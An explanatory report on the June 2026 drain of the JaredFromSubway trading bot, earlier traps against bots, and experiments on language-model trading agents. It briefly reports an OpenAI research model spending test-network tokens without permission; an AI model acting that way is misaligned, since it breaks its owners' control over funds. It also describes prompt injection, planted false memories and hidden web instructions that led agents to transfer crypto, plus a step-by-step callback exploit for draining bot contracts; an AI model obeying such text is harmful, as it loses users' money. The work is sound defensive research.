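### How much the bot lost

The tokens taken in the sweep were worth about $7.48 million. This included $2.57 million in WETH, at CertiK's price of about $1,742 per WETH, and $4.91 million in USDC and USDT.

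The widely repeated figure of $15 million came from an account on X that used the bot's name and the handle @jaredsmev. The Block considers the account a likely impersonator. It had changed its username eight times and had posted promotions before, including one for a token. In a 2023 interview, a representative of the bot had said the bot had no public social media accounts. The Block also found that no security firm had traced a loss of more than about $7.5 million.

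The claim spread anyway. The account offered a reward several times, and Protos calls these offers scams. The news site Cointelegraph reposted one to its 2.9 million followers, then deleted the repost. SC Media's *JaredFromSubway MEV bot loses $15 million in exploit* presented the offers as coming from the bot's operator. BeInCrypto's *Ethereum MEV King “Jaredfromsubway” Speaks Out After Massive $15 Million Exploit* (2026) combined the $15 million claim with a genuine offer that the operator had made on the blockchain.

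BlockSec, a security company that analysed the theft, reported that the attack transaction it identified caused a loss of about $7.5 million, and it attributed the $15 million figure to "jaredFromSubway's claim". It nonetheless used $15 million when adding up the week's thefts, which makes the figure look more authoritative. Using $7.5 million instead would reduce its headline total from about $18 million to about $11 million.

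The operator's genuine offer provides a separate check on the total stolen. The operator asked for 2,150 ETH, which Protos describes as approximately half of the stolen funds. If the operator meant exactly half, they put the total at 4,300 ETH, or about $7.5 million. The operator sent the offer from the bot's own address, which requires its private key, so it is much better evidence than a post on X.

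The full loss could still be larger than the amount swept. The Block says it was unclear whether the attack had affected other contracts or funds. But nobody has identified another transaction that would account for the missing $7.5 million, so the X account is the only support for the higher figure.

### The operator's offer and the stolen funds

On 22 June, the operator sent the attackers a message attached to an Ethereum transaction. It began "Well played", and in it the operator offered them half the money as a white-hat bounty, a reward for a hacker who returns the rest. Protos reports that the operator also set a 48-hour deadline and threatened legal action. MEXC's *After a $7.5 Million Loss, Can Ethereum Finally Fix MEV?* (2026) identifies the sender as "ae13". These are the last four characters of the address CertiK lists for jaredfromsubway.eth, which supports the message's authenticity.

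By then, the attackers had begun to move the money. They exchanged the dollar tokens through the trading service CoW Protocol. The Block reports that they ended up with about 4,427 ETH and had put 1,000 of it into Tornado Cash, a mixer that pools deposits from many users to make withdrawals harder to trace.

CertiK later counted 3,000 ETH in Tornado Cash. The attackers had also exchanged 1,422 ETH for about $2.44 million in DAI, another dollar token, and still held the DAI when CertiK published its analysis. Those two amounts make up all but 2 of the 4,424 ETH in CertiK's count, so the attackers had evidently not returned the 2,150 ETH. Blockaid also reported that nobody had recovered any of the funds.

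Protos found that other people also wrote to the attackers on the blockchain, saying the bot had sandwiched their trades and asking for compensation from the stolen money. One called the attackers "our Robin Hood in a White Hat".

Nobody has publicly identified the attackers. The Block last updated its report on 19 October 2026, and it still describes their identity as unclear.

### Whether other bots would have made the same trades

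The theft shows that the weakness existed in a major bot. Its operator had traded successfully for more than three years without dealing with the problem, even though the rules for approvals are public and a mistake can be very expensive.

A single theft can't show how many other bots have the same weakness. The attackers would look for a bot that held a lot of money and traded with new contracts automatically, and JaredFromSubway did both. A smaller or more selective bot might never have encountered a bait trade, or might have rejected it.

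The ledger could help show whether other bots shared JaredFromSubway's weakness. The fake pools were public, so other bots could have traded in them during those 21 hours, but the published analyses cover only one victim. If rival bots traded with the wrappers and then cancelled their unused approvals, JaredFromSubway's mistake was unusual. If they left approvals open but held too little money for the attackers to bother with, the weakness is probably widespread. If no rival bots traded with the wrappers, the result would be harder to interpret, because they might have filtered out the new tokens, been unable to use the wrappers, or been too slow to get the trades. Counting every address that gave an approval to any of the 131 fake tokens would help to separate these possibilities.

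## Traps found on the chain from 2021 to 2025

People were setting traps for trading bots five years before the JaredFromSubway attack. Some described their traps publicly, and researchers have since searched the ledger for unreported attacks. These traps are good evidence that bots will take a manufactured profit, but weaker evidence about JaredFromSubway's particular mistake, because most of them didn't rely on leftover approvals.

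### The Salmonella token

In March 2021, Nathan Worsley, a bot trader, created a token called Salmonella to catch sandwich bots. His main target was the bot run by Ethermine, a group of the miners who then assembled Ethereum's blocks. Ethermine had announced its move into this kind of trading only days earlier, according to CoinDesk's *Bad Sandwich*.

The Salmonella token worked normally for Worsley's own accounts. For anyone else, it delivered only 10% of the stated amount but logged the full amount. Worsley set up a Uniswap pool of Salmonella and ether, then broadcast orders for Salmonella that accepted a very poor price. He offered low fees, so the orders waited in the public queue where bots could see them.

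For example, a bot might calculate that 10 ETH would buy 1,000 Salmonella tokens. After paying 10 ETH into the pool, it would receive only 100 tokens, so its attempt to sell 1,000 would fail. Selling the 100 would hardly help, because only 10 of them would reach the pool. The bot's ether would stay in the pool, where Worsley could collect it.

The failed sale didn't undo the purchase because the two were separate transactions, and Ethermine's bot seems not to have required both to succeed. Worsley found many failed transactions in the bot's history, and its contract held assorted tokens from trades that had gone wrong.

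Worsley said the trap took 68 ETH from Ethermine within a few hours and another 35 ETH a few hours later. It also drained much smaller amounts from about 17 other sandwich contracts. CoinDesk put the total from Ethermine at 130 ETH, or about $250,000, and reported that Worsley had used a second token called Listeria. Worsley's two figures total 103 ETH. Listeria may account for the other 27 ETH, but neither Worsley nor CoinDesk gives a breakdown.

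The 17 smaller victims are more informative than the amount of money taken, because they show that the weakness was not limited to Ethermine's bot, which was new and could have been an exception. About 18 contracts failed in the same way within a few days, so the weakness must have been fairly common among sandwich bots in early 2021.

We can't tell from Worsley's account what share of bots had the weakness, because he didn't count the bots that saw his orders and ignored them. Trap-setters who catch nothing also have little reason to publish. Worsley ran the trap for a couple of days, and his takings fell quickly as operators learned to detect the token.

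### How bots and traps adapted

According to the security company Zellic, bots have adopted two protections against tokens like Salmonella. They simulate the whole sandwich in advance, and they pay the block builder only if the trade makes money, so the builder has no reason to include a losing trade.

Zellic also describes a token that defeats the simulation by checking whether a Flashbots builder is producing the current block. The result differs between a simulation and the live chain, so the token can deliver the full amount in the simulation and only a fraction of it on the live chain.

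Because the payment is conditional, a bot that has lost money doesn't pay the builder, and the builder would normally leave the trade out. In Zellic's example, the token pays the builder instead so that the trade is included.

Zellic thinks the two protections mostly stop this kind of trap. Even when the trap works, the bot can lose only what it put into the trade, whereas losses from other traps are not limited to that amount.

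### How a token can take money from a bot's contract

Yang and colleagues studied attacks that go after all the tokens in a bot's contract. These attacks exploit the way some exchanges collect payment.

On Uniswap v2, a bot can send its payment to the pool before requesting a swap. On Uniswap v3, the pool sends out its tokens first and then collects payment through a callback, which is a call to a function in the bot's contract. A bot that trades on v3 must accept these calls from pools and pay when called, so its contract needs a way to tell a genuine pool from a fake one.

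On Ethereum, a contract can check which address called it and which account (`tx.origin`) started the whole transaction. In an honest trade, the searcher's account starts the transaction, the bot's contract calls the pool, and the pool calls the bot back.

The contract can't simply compare the caller with one stored address, because the bot deals with a great many pools. Some operators therefore check only that their own account started the transaction. This stops a stranger from calling the contract directly, but it doesn't stop a malicious contract that the bot itself has brought into the trade. An attack of this kind has five steps:

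1. The attacker creates a token whose transfer function also contains a call to the target bot's contract.
2. The attacker opens a pool for the token and makes a trade there look profitable.
3. The searcher's program finds the opportunity and sends a transaction to take it.
4. The pool transfers the malicious token during the trade, which runs the attacker's code.
5. That code calls the bot's contract and asks for a payment. The searcher started the transaction, so the check passes and the contract sends its tokens to the attacker.

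The stolen tokens can be unrelated to the trade. A bot that put 1 WETH into the trade could lose all its WETH and then its dollar tokens. The theft finishes within the transaction and doesn't need a leftover approval. In the June 2026 attack that Blockaid describes, by contrast, the bot's approvals stayed open and the attackers used them afterwards.

A simulation that tracked all the bot's balances should reveal a theft like this. Presumably the victims checked only the tokens in the trade, didn't simulate at all, or traded a token that behaved differently in simulation.

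A bot's contract can reliably check whether its caller is a genuine Uniswap pool by calculating the pool's address from its two tokens, its fee and the factory that made it, then comparing the result with the caller's address. Yang and colleagues report that this check uses 449 gas per call, gas being the unit in which Ethereum measures computation and charges fees. A bot that makes 10,000 trades a month would use about 4.5 million gas on this check, compared with 80,000 for checking who started the transaction.

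At an assumed price of 10 gwei (billionths of an ether) per gas, the saving is about 0.044 ETH a month, or roughly $115 at the ether price in the study. That is too little to justify the risk for an operator with tens of thousands of dollars in the contract. The saving matters more to a bot that earns less than a dollar a trade, and the danger is easy to overlook until somebody exploits it.

### A search through 66 million transactions

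To find these attacks, Yang and colleagues started with every transaction in their data sent to one of 6,554 bot contracts, then narrowed the set in stages.

| Step | Transactions left |
|---|---:|
| Collect transactions to the bot contracts, January 2021 to May 2025 | 65,758,934 |
| Keep those in which an unfamiliar contract calls the bot, and the bot's tokens then move or the bot approves a transfer | 164,404 |
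| Keep those in which the unfamiliar contract uses a callback meant for somebody else, such as a Uniswap pool | 104 |
| Check each remaining transaction by hand | 104 |

A contract counted as unfamiliar if the bot had never dealt with it before. This rule alone would produce many false alarms, because a bot trading with a new pool for the first time also receives a call from an unfamiliar contract and pays it. The callback rule removed nearly all of these false alarms.

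In the final check, the researchers traced the stolen tokens to the accounts that received them. They counted an account as an attacker's only if it had no earlier dealings with the victim, had created malicious contracts for the attack, and had done almost nothing else. Several of the researchers checked each result, and all 104 transactions passed.

The attacks took about $2.76 million from 36 bot contracts between July 2021, when a bot lost 30 ETH, and April 2025. The largest took 250 ETH, worth about $636,000, or nearly a quarter of the total. The average attack took about $26,500.

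Each victim appears in almost three of the 104 attacks on average. Some operators may not have fixed the flaw after a first theft, but an attacker might also have taken different tokens from the same bot in separate transactions, so the number of incidents could be somewhat lower than 104.

Only three of the 104 attacks had appeared in public reports before. Operators rarely have a reason to announce a loss, and the average theft was too small to make the news. Public reports are therefore a poor guide to how often bots lose money to this type of attack. The JaredFromSubway theft was much harder to miss because it took 2.7 times as much as all 104 attacks combined.

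The number of attacks was probably higher than 104. Yang and colleagues say they weren't trying to find every attack and that their method may miss some. A filter that passes only genuine items is usually strict enough to reject some genuine ones too. The team couldn't check the other 164,300 candidates by hand, so nobody knows how many attacks are among them.

The search misses some traps. It would not find Salmonella, because the token never called the bot's contract. The bot itself paid the pool and received too little in return.

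This study would probably have missed the June 2026 method too, because the fake wrappers did not need to call the bot back. The final sweep was a transaction to the attackers' own contract, so it would not have been among the 66 million transactions. If someone had drained a smaller bot through leftover approvals in 2023, the study would not have found it.

The study's total of $2.76 million also excludes losses to people who control how blocks are built, because Yang and colleagues assume an attacker without such control. In 2023, a rogue validator, one of the participants who take turns adding blocks, drained about $25 million from sandwich bots, according to BeInCrypto's *Ethereum’s Most Notorious MEV Bot Loses $7.5 Million in On-Chain Honeypot Trap*. That is about nine times the study's total.

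### Malicious tokens, pools and refund addresses

Of the 104 attacks, 101 used a malicious token. In one well-documented case, an attacker used a token called Destroyer Inu to take 22 ETH from a bot on 1 July 2024. The bot's contract had obfuscated code, which made the flaw harder for analysis tools to find but didn't stop the attacker. In the study, 14 of the 36 victims had obfuscated code.

The other three attacks used a malicious pool. In an attack in March 2025, both tokens in the pool were harmless, but the pool contract called the bot and took its money, so checking the tokens would not have protected the operator.

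Yang and colleagues also found an attack that needed no malicious token or pool. It used BackRunMe, a service that shows searchers other people's orders. A searcher who profits from an order must send a refund to an address chosen by whoever submitted it. The attacker submitted an order for ordinary tokens and gave a malicious contract as the refund address. When a searcher's bot sent the refund, the contract called back into the bot and took its tokens.

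The researchers think attackers turned to this method because searchers had begun to check that tokens follow the ERC-20 standard. They present it as a recent variant and analyse one real transaction, so it's hard to tell how common the method is. They found it only after changing their search to look for contracts that should never call a bot. The original search had missed it, so there were more than 104 attacks on these bots.

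The refund attack also suggests that bad tokens are only part of the problem. Any contract that runs during the bot's transaction can attempt the theft, even one included only to receive money.

### How many bots had the flaw

Yang and colleagues built a tool, SKANF, to estimate how many bots an attacker could have robbed. It analyses a contract's compiled code, so it doesn't need the operator's source code.

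The tool first works out the possible paths through obfuscated code. It then takes the bot's past transactions as starting points and replaces parts of their input with unknowns to find what an outsider could change. It flags a contract if an outsider could choose who receives a token transfer or an approval. For each flagged contract, it tries to build a transaction that steals the tokens, and tests it on a private copy of the chain.

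The tool flagged 1,046 of the 6,554 contracts (16%) and produced a working theft for 394 of those flagged (6% of the total). The 394 are solid evidence because the researchers ran each theft and confirmed that the tokens moved. The other 652 are harder to judge. The researchers examined 100 contracts where the tool had failed to build a theft and found that the main reason was the difficulty of finding inputs that satisfied several calls at once. An attacker who searched for longer might find such inputs.

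In a further test, the tool flagged 27 of the 36 contracts that attackers had actually robbed. Those 27 accounted for $2.45 million of the $2.76 million in losses. Three older analysis tools flagged none.

These percentages describe contract addresses, and some operators deploy the same program at several addresses. The 6,554 addresses held 5,389 distinct programs. The sample came from earlier studies, public dashboards and detection tools, so it probably leaves out some small or short-lived bots.

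Thefts from the vulnerable contracts would have taken about $566,000 at their balances on 5 June 2025, or roughly $1,400 per contract. The widely quoted estimate of $10.6 million adds up the highest balance each contract ever held. Those peaks came at different times, so no attacker could have taken the full amount on any one day. The estimate also includes older versions of some contracts that their operators have since replaced.

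Both figures cover only seven major tokens and only the thefts that the tool could carry out, so the true amounts were higher. The figures probably differ because many of these bots had stopped trading or moved their money elsewhere. Attackers had taken an average of $26,500 per theft, which suggests that they chose well-funded bots and attacked while the bots still held the money.

Only some of this exposure involves bait. To rob 141 of the 394 contracts, an attacker would have had to get the operator's own account to start the transaction, which is what a bait trade does. The other 253 had even weaker protection, and an attacker could have robbed them without tricking anyone. Yang and colleagues don't divide the $10.6 million between the two groups, so that total isn't an estimate of what bots could lose to bait trades.

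None of these tests measures how many bots would leave an approval open with a stranger's contract. SKANF searches for functions that an outsider can misuse. A bot with perfect access checks could pass and still approve a fake wrapper, because approving the wrapper is part of the trade its operator intended.

### How common trap tokens are on exchanges

Trading bots search for profit in a market where trap tokens are very common. *Why Trick Me* tested 10,000 randomly chosen Uniswap pools and classed 8,443 of them as traps. The traps fall into four types, and many pools had more than one type.

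| Type of trap | What happens to the buyer | Pools |
|---|---|---:|
| Invalid buy | Pays, but receives less than half the expected tokens | 2,395 |
| Unauthorized transfer | Receives the tokens, then loses them without having approved a transfer | 5,083 |
| Cannot sell | Tries to sell, but the transaction fails | 5,104 |
| Invalid sell | Sells, but receives less than half the expected payment | 3,216 |

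Salmonella belongs to the first type, which was the least common. The study suggests that traders can detect these tokens more easily by simulation, because the fault appears as soon as they buy.

With 10,000 pools, chance could have shifted the 84% figure by only about one percentage point. Classification errors are a bigger concern. Some legitimate tokens, such as USDC, allow their issuer to block addresses, and the method can't distinguish this from a trap. It also misses traps that their creators haven't yet switched on, which would shift the figure in the opposite direction.

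*A Sea of Coins* (Naviglio, Tarantelli and Lillo, 2025) examined 17,194 tokens launched on Uniswap V2 between 10 October and 2 December 2024 and classed 15,114 of them (88%) as honeypots. It counted a token as a honeypot if either of two commercial detection services flagged it. This method catches more traps than requiring both services to agree, but it also wrongly flags more tokens.

The share of trading that involves traps is lower than these percentages. In the 2024 data, the median honeypot had 42 trades, while the median sellable token had 363. Most trap tokens attract little trading and soon disappear.

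Honeypot tokens look very profitable on paper. Naviglio and colleagues simulated a program that bought a small amount of each new token after its 60th trade and sold when the pool's reserves implied a large enough gain. Its simulated profit was 2,180 ETH, of which 2,164 ETH, or 99%, came from honeypots. Nobody could have collected that 2,164 ETH, because the tokens couldn't be sold. One token accounted for 1,056 ETH.

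This is strong evidence that a bot can't judge an opportunity from reserves alone. A program that ranked new tokens in this market by apparent profit would have put the traps at the top. A real trading bot would avoid many of them by simulating a sale before buying, which the program in the study didn't do.

### Whether the traps are meant for bots

Most trap tokens probably aren't aimed at bots in particular, and the same token can catch a trading bot or a novice investor. *From Programming Bugs to Multimillion-Dollar Scams* (2023) names both as targets of tokens like these, because neither can understand the contracts very well.

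People are certainly among the victims. *Pump-and-Dump meets Honeypot Tokens* (Cernera, La Morgia and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,677 events in which organisers on Telegram told their followers to buy a token all at once. In 2,629 of them, the token was a honeypot, and the organisers made more than $7 million in total. Nearly all of this happened on BNB Smart Chain, a cheaper network that copies Ethereum's design.

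One of these tokens, VAULT, worked much like Salmonella. In October 2022, its creator allowed only four prepared accounts to receive it, so anyone else who bought it got nothing. After the announcement, 33 addresses spent about $1,589 on the token, while the creator's accounts traded among themselves to imitate a rising market. A bot following the price would have received the same false signal as the Telegram followers.

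How much a bot can lose to such tokens depends on how long it holds them. A sandwich or arbitrage bot sells within the same block, so its simulation will usually reveal a token that it can't sell. If the creator blocks sales an hour later, the bot has already sold. These bots are more vulnerable to tokens that behave differently in simulation, or that attack the bot's contract during the trade.

Sniper bots are much more exposed. They buy new tokens as soon as trading begins, to resell them later at a higher price, but a token's creator can block sales in the meantime. *Token Spammers, Rug Pulls, and SniperBots* (2022) identified 130 addresses on BNB Smart Chain and 64 on Ethereum that probably belonged to such bots. It also conjectures that exit scams, in which a token's creator takes the pool's money and disappears, are profitable partly because sniper bots buy from every new pool.

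The evidence for this on Ethereum is mixed. The 64 addresses had traded in 30% of the scam pools but made only 3.5% of the trades there, so the scams must have had many other buyers. The study identified the bots by their rapid purchases in scam pools. This excluded any sniper bot that avoided scams, so the sample can't show what proportion of these bots fall for them.

A well-designed sniper bot may still buy worthless tokens. An operator who spends a few dollars on every new token may expect to lose most of the time and hope that a few large gains will cover the losses. That can be a reasonable gamble if each trap takes only the price of the token, but it is a much worse one if a single token can empty the bot's contract.

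## Experiments on trading agents run by language models

The bots described so far follow rules that a programmer wrote. Since late 2024, developers have also built trading agents that use a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to choose trades. In experiments, false news, false memories and fake contracts can steer these agents, although many of the cruder tricks fail against recent models. None of the main experiments tests the kind of trap that caught JaredFromSubway, in which a fake market pays real profits before the theft.

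### How a language model chooses a trade

Where a conventional bot compares a gain with its costs, a language model reads a body of text, called its context, and produces the next action. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, write the context at time *t* as

cₜ = (pₜ, dₜ, k, hₜ).

Here pₜ is the user's instructions, dₜ is external data (such as prices, web pages and social media posts), k is fixed background knowledge, and hₜ is the stored history of earlier interactions. The model assigns each possible sequence of actions a probability that depends on the context, and the agent carries out the most probable sequence.

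The model learned this rule from its training data, so nobody can read it in the code. An attacker can use a pool's reserves to calculate exactly how much a profit-maximising bot will trade, but can't do this for an agent run by a language model. However, the operator can't be sure what will persuade the agent either.

*Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) describes how trading agents work in ElizaOS, an open-source framework for building them. The agent puts wallet balances, prices and past conversations into the model's context. The model picks an action, such as a token swap, and the agent then updates its memory. Optional plugins hold the private keys and carry out the trades, so the model never handles the keys.

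When a model picks "swap", the plugin may give the approval needed to complete it without ever showing that approval to the model. If the plugin leaves a residual allowance, a more careful model wouldn't prevent a theft that uses it.

An attacker can also use any part of the context for prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that a model will read, in the hope that the model will follow them. A conventional bot can't follow instructions hidden in a token's name. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agents that buy and sell, lists token names, contract descriptions and transaction memos as possible hiding places. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) adds transaction records displayed as text, and notes that the attacker often wants an approval, a transfer or a signature.

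It's unclear how much money language models control on blockchains. Yu and colleagues, two of whom work for the crypto investor Pantera Capital, examined ten prominent projects and found that only three actively traded pooled funds. Even where a wallet was public, they couldn't tell whether the agent or a person had started each trade. Two of the three had listed assets, of $138,957 and $42,400 in November 2025. Attackers could take far less from either than the $7.5 million that one bot lost, which may be one reason most of the evidence comes from experiments.

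### Injected instructions and false memories

Patlan and colleagues began with a simple attack on an ElizaOS agent that had an X account and an Ethereum wallet. They replied to the agent on X and asked it to send them 0.001 ETH. The agent did so, first on a test network, where the tokens have little value, and then with real ether.

The researchers then marked all outside text as data and told the model not to follow harmful instructions in it. This stopped the attack except when the agent's owner had recently made a genuine transfer through another channel. The record of that transfer in the agent's memory seems to have made the attacker's request look routine.

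An attacker can also write to the agent's memory. The researchers sent the agent a message on the chat service Discord that contained an invented history of earlier exchanges and ended with a harmless question. The agent answered the question and stored the whole message. When a user on X later asked for a transfer of ether on the test network, the agent sent it to the attackers' address. The agent used one memory for all its channels, so the attackers never had to contact the user.

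CrAIBench is a set of 135 multi-step blockchain tasks with 564 attacks, built to measure how often attacks on blockchain agents succeed. Its developers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. They planted the same core instructions either in the data the agent retrieved or in its memory. An attack succeeded if the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as buying a different token from the one the user requested.

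The table gives the results for two of the models on the trading tasks. All three prompts marked retrieved text as data. The security prompt also included a warning about risky instructions in the model's memory and tools, and the confirmation prompt included an instruction to ask the user before any transaction.

| Model and prompt | Tasks completed without an attack (of 78) | Success of injected text | Success of false memory |
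|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o, default | 68 | 75% | 96% |
| GPT-4o, security | 71 | 22% | 74% |
| GPT-4o, confirmation | 11 | 4% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, default | 74 | 0.8% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, security | 73 | 0.3% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, confirmation | 61 | 0.2% | 36% |

Claude Sonnet 3.7 almost never followed instructions in the injected text, but it often followed the same instructions when they appeared in its memory. Across all tasks and prompts, attacks using false memories succeeded against it 55% of the time.

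The confirmation prompt worked best against false memories, but it cut GPT-4o's completed tasks from 68 to 11, presumably because the test had no user to confirm them. Waiting for a person's confirmation also means the agent no longer trades autonomously.

The benchmark puts the false memories directly into the agent's context, so it measures how agents respond to them but not how often an attacker could plant them. The Discord attack shows that planting them was possible in one real system.

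Training was a more promising defence than prompting. The researchers gave a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 14B, extra training on examples that included false memories. Across 121 such attacks, the success rate fell from 85.1% to 1.7%, and the model completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before. But the tests used single-step tasks, and the training examples contained attacks of the same general kind, so an attacker with a new approach might do better.

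All these models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the results are weak evidence of how often current agents fail. They are still good evidence that memory was a separate weakness in 2025.

An attacker can manipulate an agent without directly ordering a payment. *Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta, 2026) tested a shopping agent that used Gemini 2.5 Flash and Google's protocol for agent payments. Text hidden in the content the agent read changed its product rankings in every trial. This attack resembles a bait trade more than a request for money does, because the attacker only makes one option look better than the others.

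### False prices, news and account records

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that trade US stocks. Each agent started with $5,000 and traded about 100 stocks over one month of replayed market data, without fees. One type of agent chose its own tools, and the other followed fixed stages of analysis and decision. The researchers falsified one kind of input at a time.

| False input | Monthly return, agent that chooses its tools | Monthly return, agent with fixed stages |
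|---|---:|---:|
| None | 7.81% | 0.91% to 0.99% |
| News | 5.26% | 5.83% |
| The agent's instructions | 0.89% | 0.57% |
| Records of past trades | 1.88% | −0.17% |
| Current holdings | 9.83% | −61.02% |

These returns are a poor measure of how badly the attacks misled the agents. In the last row, the first agent's records always showed no shares of one stock, so it kept buying. The market rose, and the agent earned more than without the attack. The other agent's records always showed that it still held a stock, so it kept selling and built up a huge bet that the price would fall. The agent with fixed stages also earned more with false news than without it. With only one month of trading, differences of a few percentage points may be chance.

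In another test, the team replaced the agent's price tool with one that worked normally until a set date, then falsely showed Microsoft and Apple shares losing about 60% of their value. The agent spent 78% of its cash on the two stocks. The next day, the tool showed normal prices again and the agent sold everything. At the reported prices, it had made about $3,000 on those shares, but the profit existed only in the false data. On the third day, the agent acted as though it still held the Apple shares.

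The delayed switch and the invented price gap resemble parts of the June 2026 JaredFromSubway attack. But the researchers had taken over the agent's source of prices. The JaredFromSubway attackers didn't need to, because their pools' prices were real and the bot could collect the gain.

More recent models also act on false information. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash a position of 300 shares and asked each for 324 trading decisions. Half the cases included an unsourced headline that regulators were investigating the company. Luna sold in 77% of the cases with the headline and never traded in those without it. The other two models sold every time the headline was included. Nearly all the sales covered the whole position.

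The researchers also replayed four hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three models sold every time in response to a fake press release from 2000. But Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions about a false news-agency tweet and a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon, and 307 of those replies included a request for confirmation. Luna's responses are the best evidence in these studies that a model may not act on a suspicious signal when a simple rule would.

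A model may sometimes seem cautious only because it remembers a hoax, though. Gemini sold in 28% of decisions when the tweet named Barack Obama, as the original did in 2013, and many of its other replies identified the hoax. When the researchers changed the name to "the President", it sold in 96% of decisions. A model would have no memory of a fake market that an attacker had just built.

Wang and Saxena then put 400 agents that traded like these models into a simulated market. The fake headline pushed the price down by about 9.6%. An automatic trading halt outside the model limited the fall to 1.1%, and requiring a second source limited it to 0.1%. A second source works less well if the attacker can supply it too. For example, the creator of a new token can do this by opening several pools.

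### Fake pools, bridges and approvals

Ghosh (2026), in *Proof-Gated Signing*, comes closest to testing recent models on malicious contracts. He gave Claude Opus 5.5 and a smaller Claude Haiku model a wallet on a private test chain and ten tasks each. Six of the tasks contained a trick:

- Both models ignored a spoofed invoice and a promoted pool that was fake.
- Neither model paid a bogus fee that a price tool had requested, though Haiku abandoned the whole task.
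- Opus refused a fake token giveaway and a request to hand over ownership of a vault. Haiku reported that it had tried to comply with both, but a safety filter in the software that ran it blocked the attempts.
- Both models proposed a deposit into a fake bridge. A bridge is a service that moves tokens between blockchains, and this one simply kept the money.

In the scripted version of the giveaway, the victim gives a malicious contract unlimited permission to take tokens, so Haiku's attempt is the closest these studies come to a language model approving such a contract. An allowlist would have stopped the bridge deposit, and so would Ghosh's guard, which checks a transaction's effects against a policy.

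Twenty trials are too few to estimate the failure rate reliably. Ghosh also told the agents that they were on a test chain, which may have affected how careful they were.

He also had Opus 5.5 review transactions that a misled agent might propose. It judged 60 harmful and 60 harmless scenarios, first from the decoded transactions alone and then with simulation results as well. It stopped 35 of the 60 harmful ones (58%) each time, but not the same 35.

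With the simulation, the reviewer stopped all five fake-pool swaps, up from one, because the simulation showed that the pool paid out only 1% of its quoted price. But the reviewer stopped none of the five attacks by an upgradeable pool, down from three. The pool's owner replaced its code after the check, so the simulation showed nothing wrong.

The upgradeable pool closely resembles the fake wrappers of June 2026, which also changed their behaviour after a simulation. There were only five cases, but the result suggests that a clean simulation can mislead a language model, not only a fixed rule.

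Judging by its totals, the reviewer also stopped all five scenarios in which the agent left an unlimited approval open for a later theft. This is encouraging, but an unlimited approval is an obvious warning sign. JaredFromSubway's approvals were for limited amounts that matched its trades, so a reviewer would have had less to notice.

Ghosh designed both the attacks and the guard, and used only Claude models. The individual failures are more informative than the overall percentages, which depend on his choice of attacks.

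### Incidents with agents' wallets

Reports from 2026 describe a few attempts to deceive agents that could spend cryptocurrency. The security company Zscaler found two live websites with hidden instructions for AI agents to make payments, according to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*. One site posed as a download page for a programming library and asked for a "license fee" of 0.0012 ETH, or about $2.

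In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) also reported the discovery. Zscaler tested 26 models in a closed environment, and four paid: two older Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The attack was a real attempt, but it has no confirmed victim. The attacker's real wallet had received some money, but no payments of the requested amount.

A larger loss reportedly occurred in May. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *X user asked Grok to translate a Morse code message*, an attacker sent the chatbot Grok's wallet a membership token that unlocked transfers. The attacker then asked Grok to translate a message and pass it to Bankrbot, a program that could move tokens from the wallet. The translation was an order to transfer tokens worth about $200,000, and Bankrbot carried it out. The account is second-hand and its details are uncertain,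 but if it is right, the attack worked by deception and did not require a stolen key.

Attackers can also use the services that relay messages between agents and language models. Frances, in *Researchers Warn Malicious AI Agent Routers Can Steal Crypto*, describes a study of 428 such services. Nine inserted malicious code into the messages, and one took ether from a researcher's wallet. Better judgement by the model wouldn't prevent these attacks, because the attacker changes the model's orders in transit or steals the key.

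*Fake AI trading agent steals crypto wallet passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a fake trading agent used to trick the people who installed it. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) covers an OpenAI research model that spent test-network tokens without permission. Nobody had deceived the model, and the tokens had little real value.

### Would a language model have avoided the June 2026 trap?

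A language model could have used warning signs that JaredFromSubway seems to have ignored. The wrappers were new and imitated well-known tokens, and a scanner had rated one of them as a likely fake. A model with access to this information might have refused to trade, or asked for confirmation as Luna did. A programmer could write a rule for each of these signs, but a model might detect others that the programmer hadn't anticipated.

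The profits could have weakened that caution. An agent with a memory would have stored a long list of successful trades from the hours when the wrappers worked normally. Attackers in Patlan and colleagues' tests had to invent a favourable history, but when a market pays out real profits first, the agent records an accurate one itself.

That doesn't prove the trap would work on a model. The false memories in those tests contained instructions, whereas a trading record contains only results, and newer models may treat both more carefully. The experiments don't settle the question because they use injected text, false data or contracts that cheat from the start. In Ghosh's slowest attack, a pool takes about 1.8% of each swap over 20 to 30 swaps and never pays the agent a profit. His reviewer stopped none of the five cases.

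Slow responses limit how much a language model could help a trading bot. Wang and Saxena measured 240 seconds, or 20 Ethereum blocks, per decision for TradingAgents, a published design in which several model-run agents discuss each trade. Arbitrage opportunities typically last one to three blocks. A single call to a model is much faster, but sandwich and arbitrage bots will probably keep using fixed rules for individual trades. An operator could still use a model to review each new contract before the bot interacts with it.

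A fairly simple experiment would test whether that works. The June contracts are on the public ledger, so researchers could run them on a private copy of the chain and offer the same trades to a fixed-rule bot and several current models. They would also need to include genuine new wrappers, because a model that refused everything unfamiliar would avoid the trap but miss the honest trades. They would mainly measure how many approvals each agent left open and how much profit from honest trades it gave up.

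## Whether this is phishing, a contract bug or something else

Security researchers disagree about what kind of attack drained JaredFromSubway. Blockaid said on X that the theft was neither a classic phishing attack nor a standard exploit of the victim's contract, according to the newsletter rwatimes (2026). CertiK blamed an "approval hijacking flaw" in the bot, and BlockSec blamed the bot's "improper approval management". Yang and colleagues had already called similar traps "MEV phishing".

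The label matters because it suggests a remedy. If the cause was a bug, the operator can fix the code and keep trading with strangers' contracts. If it was phishing, the operator also needs to limit whom the bot deals with, because somebody can lure the fixed bot into a different trap.

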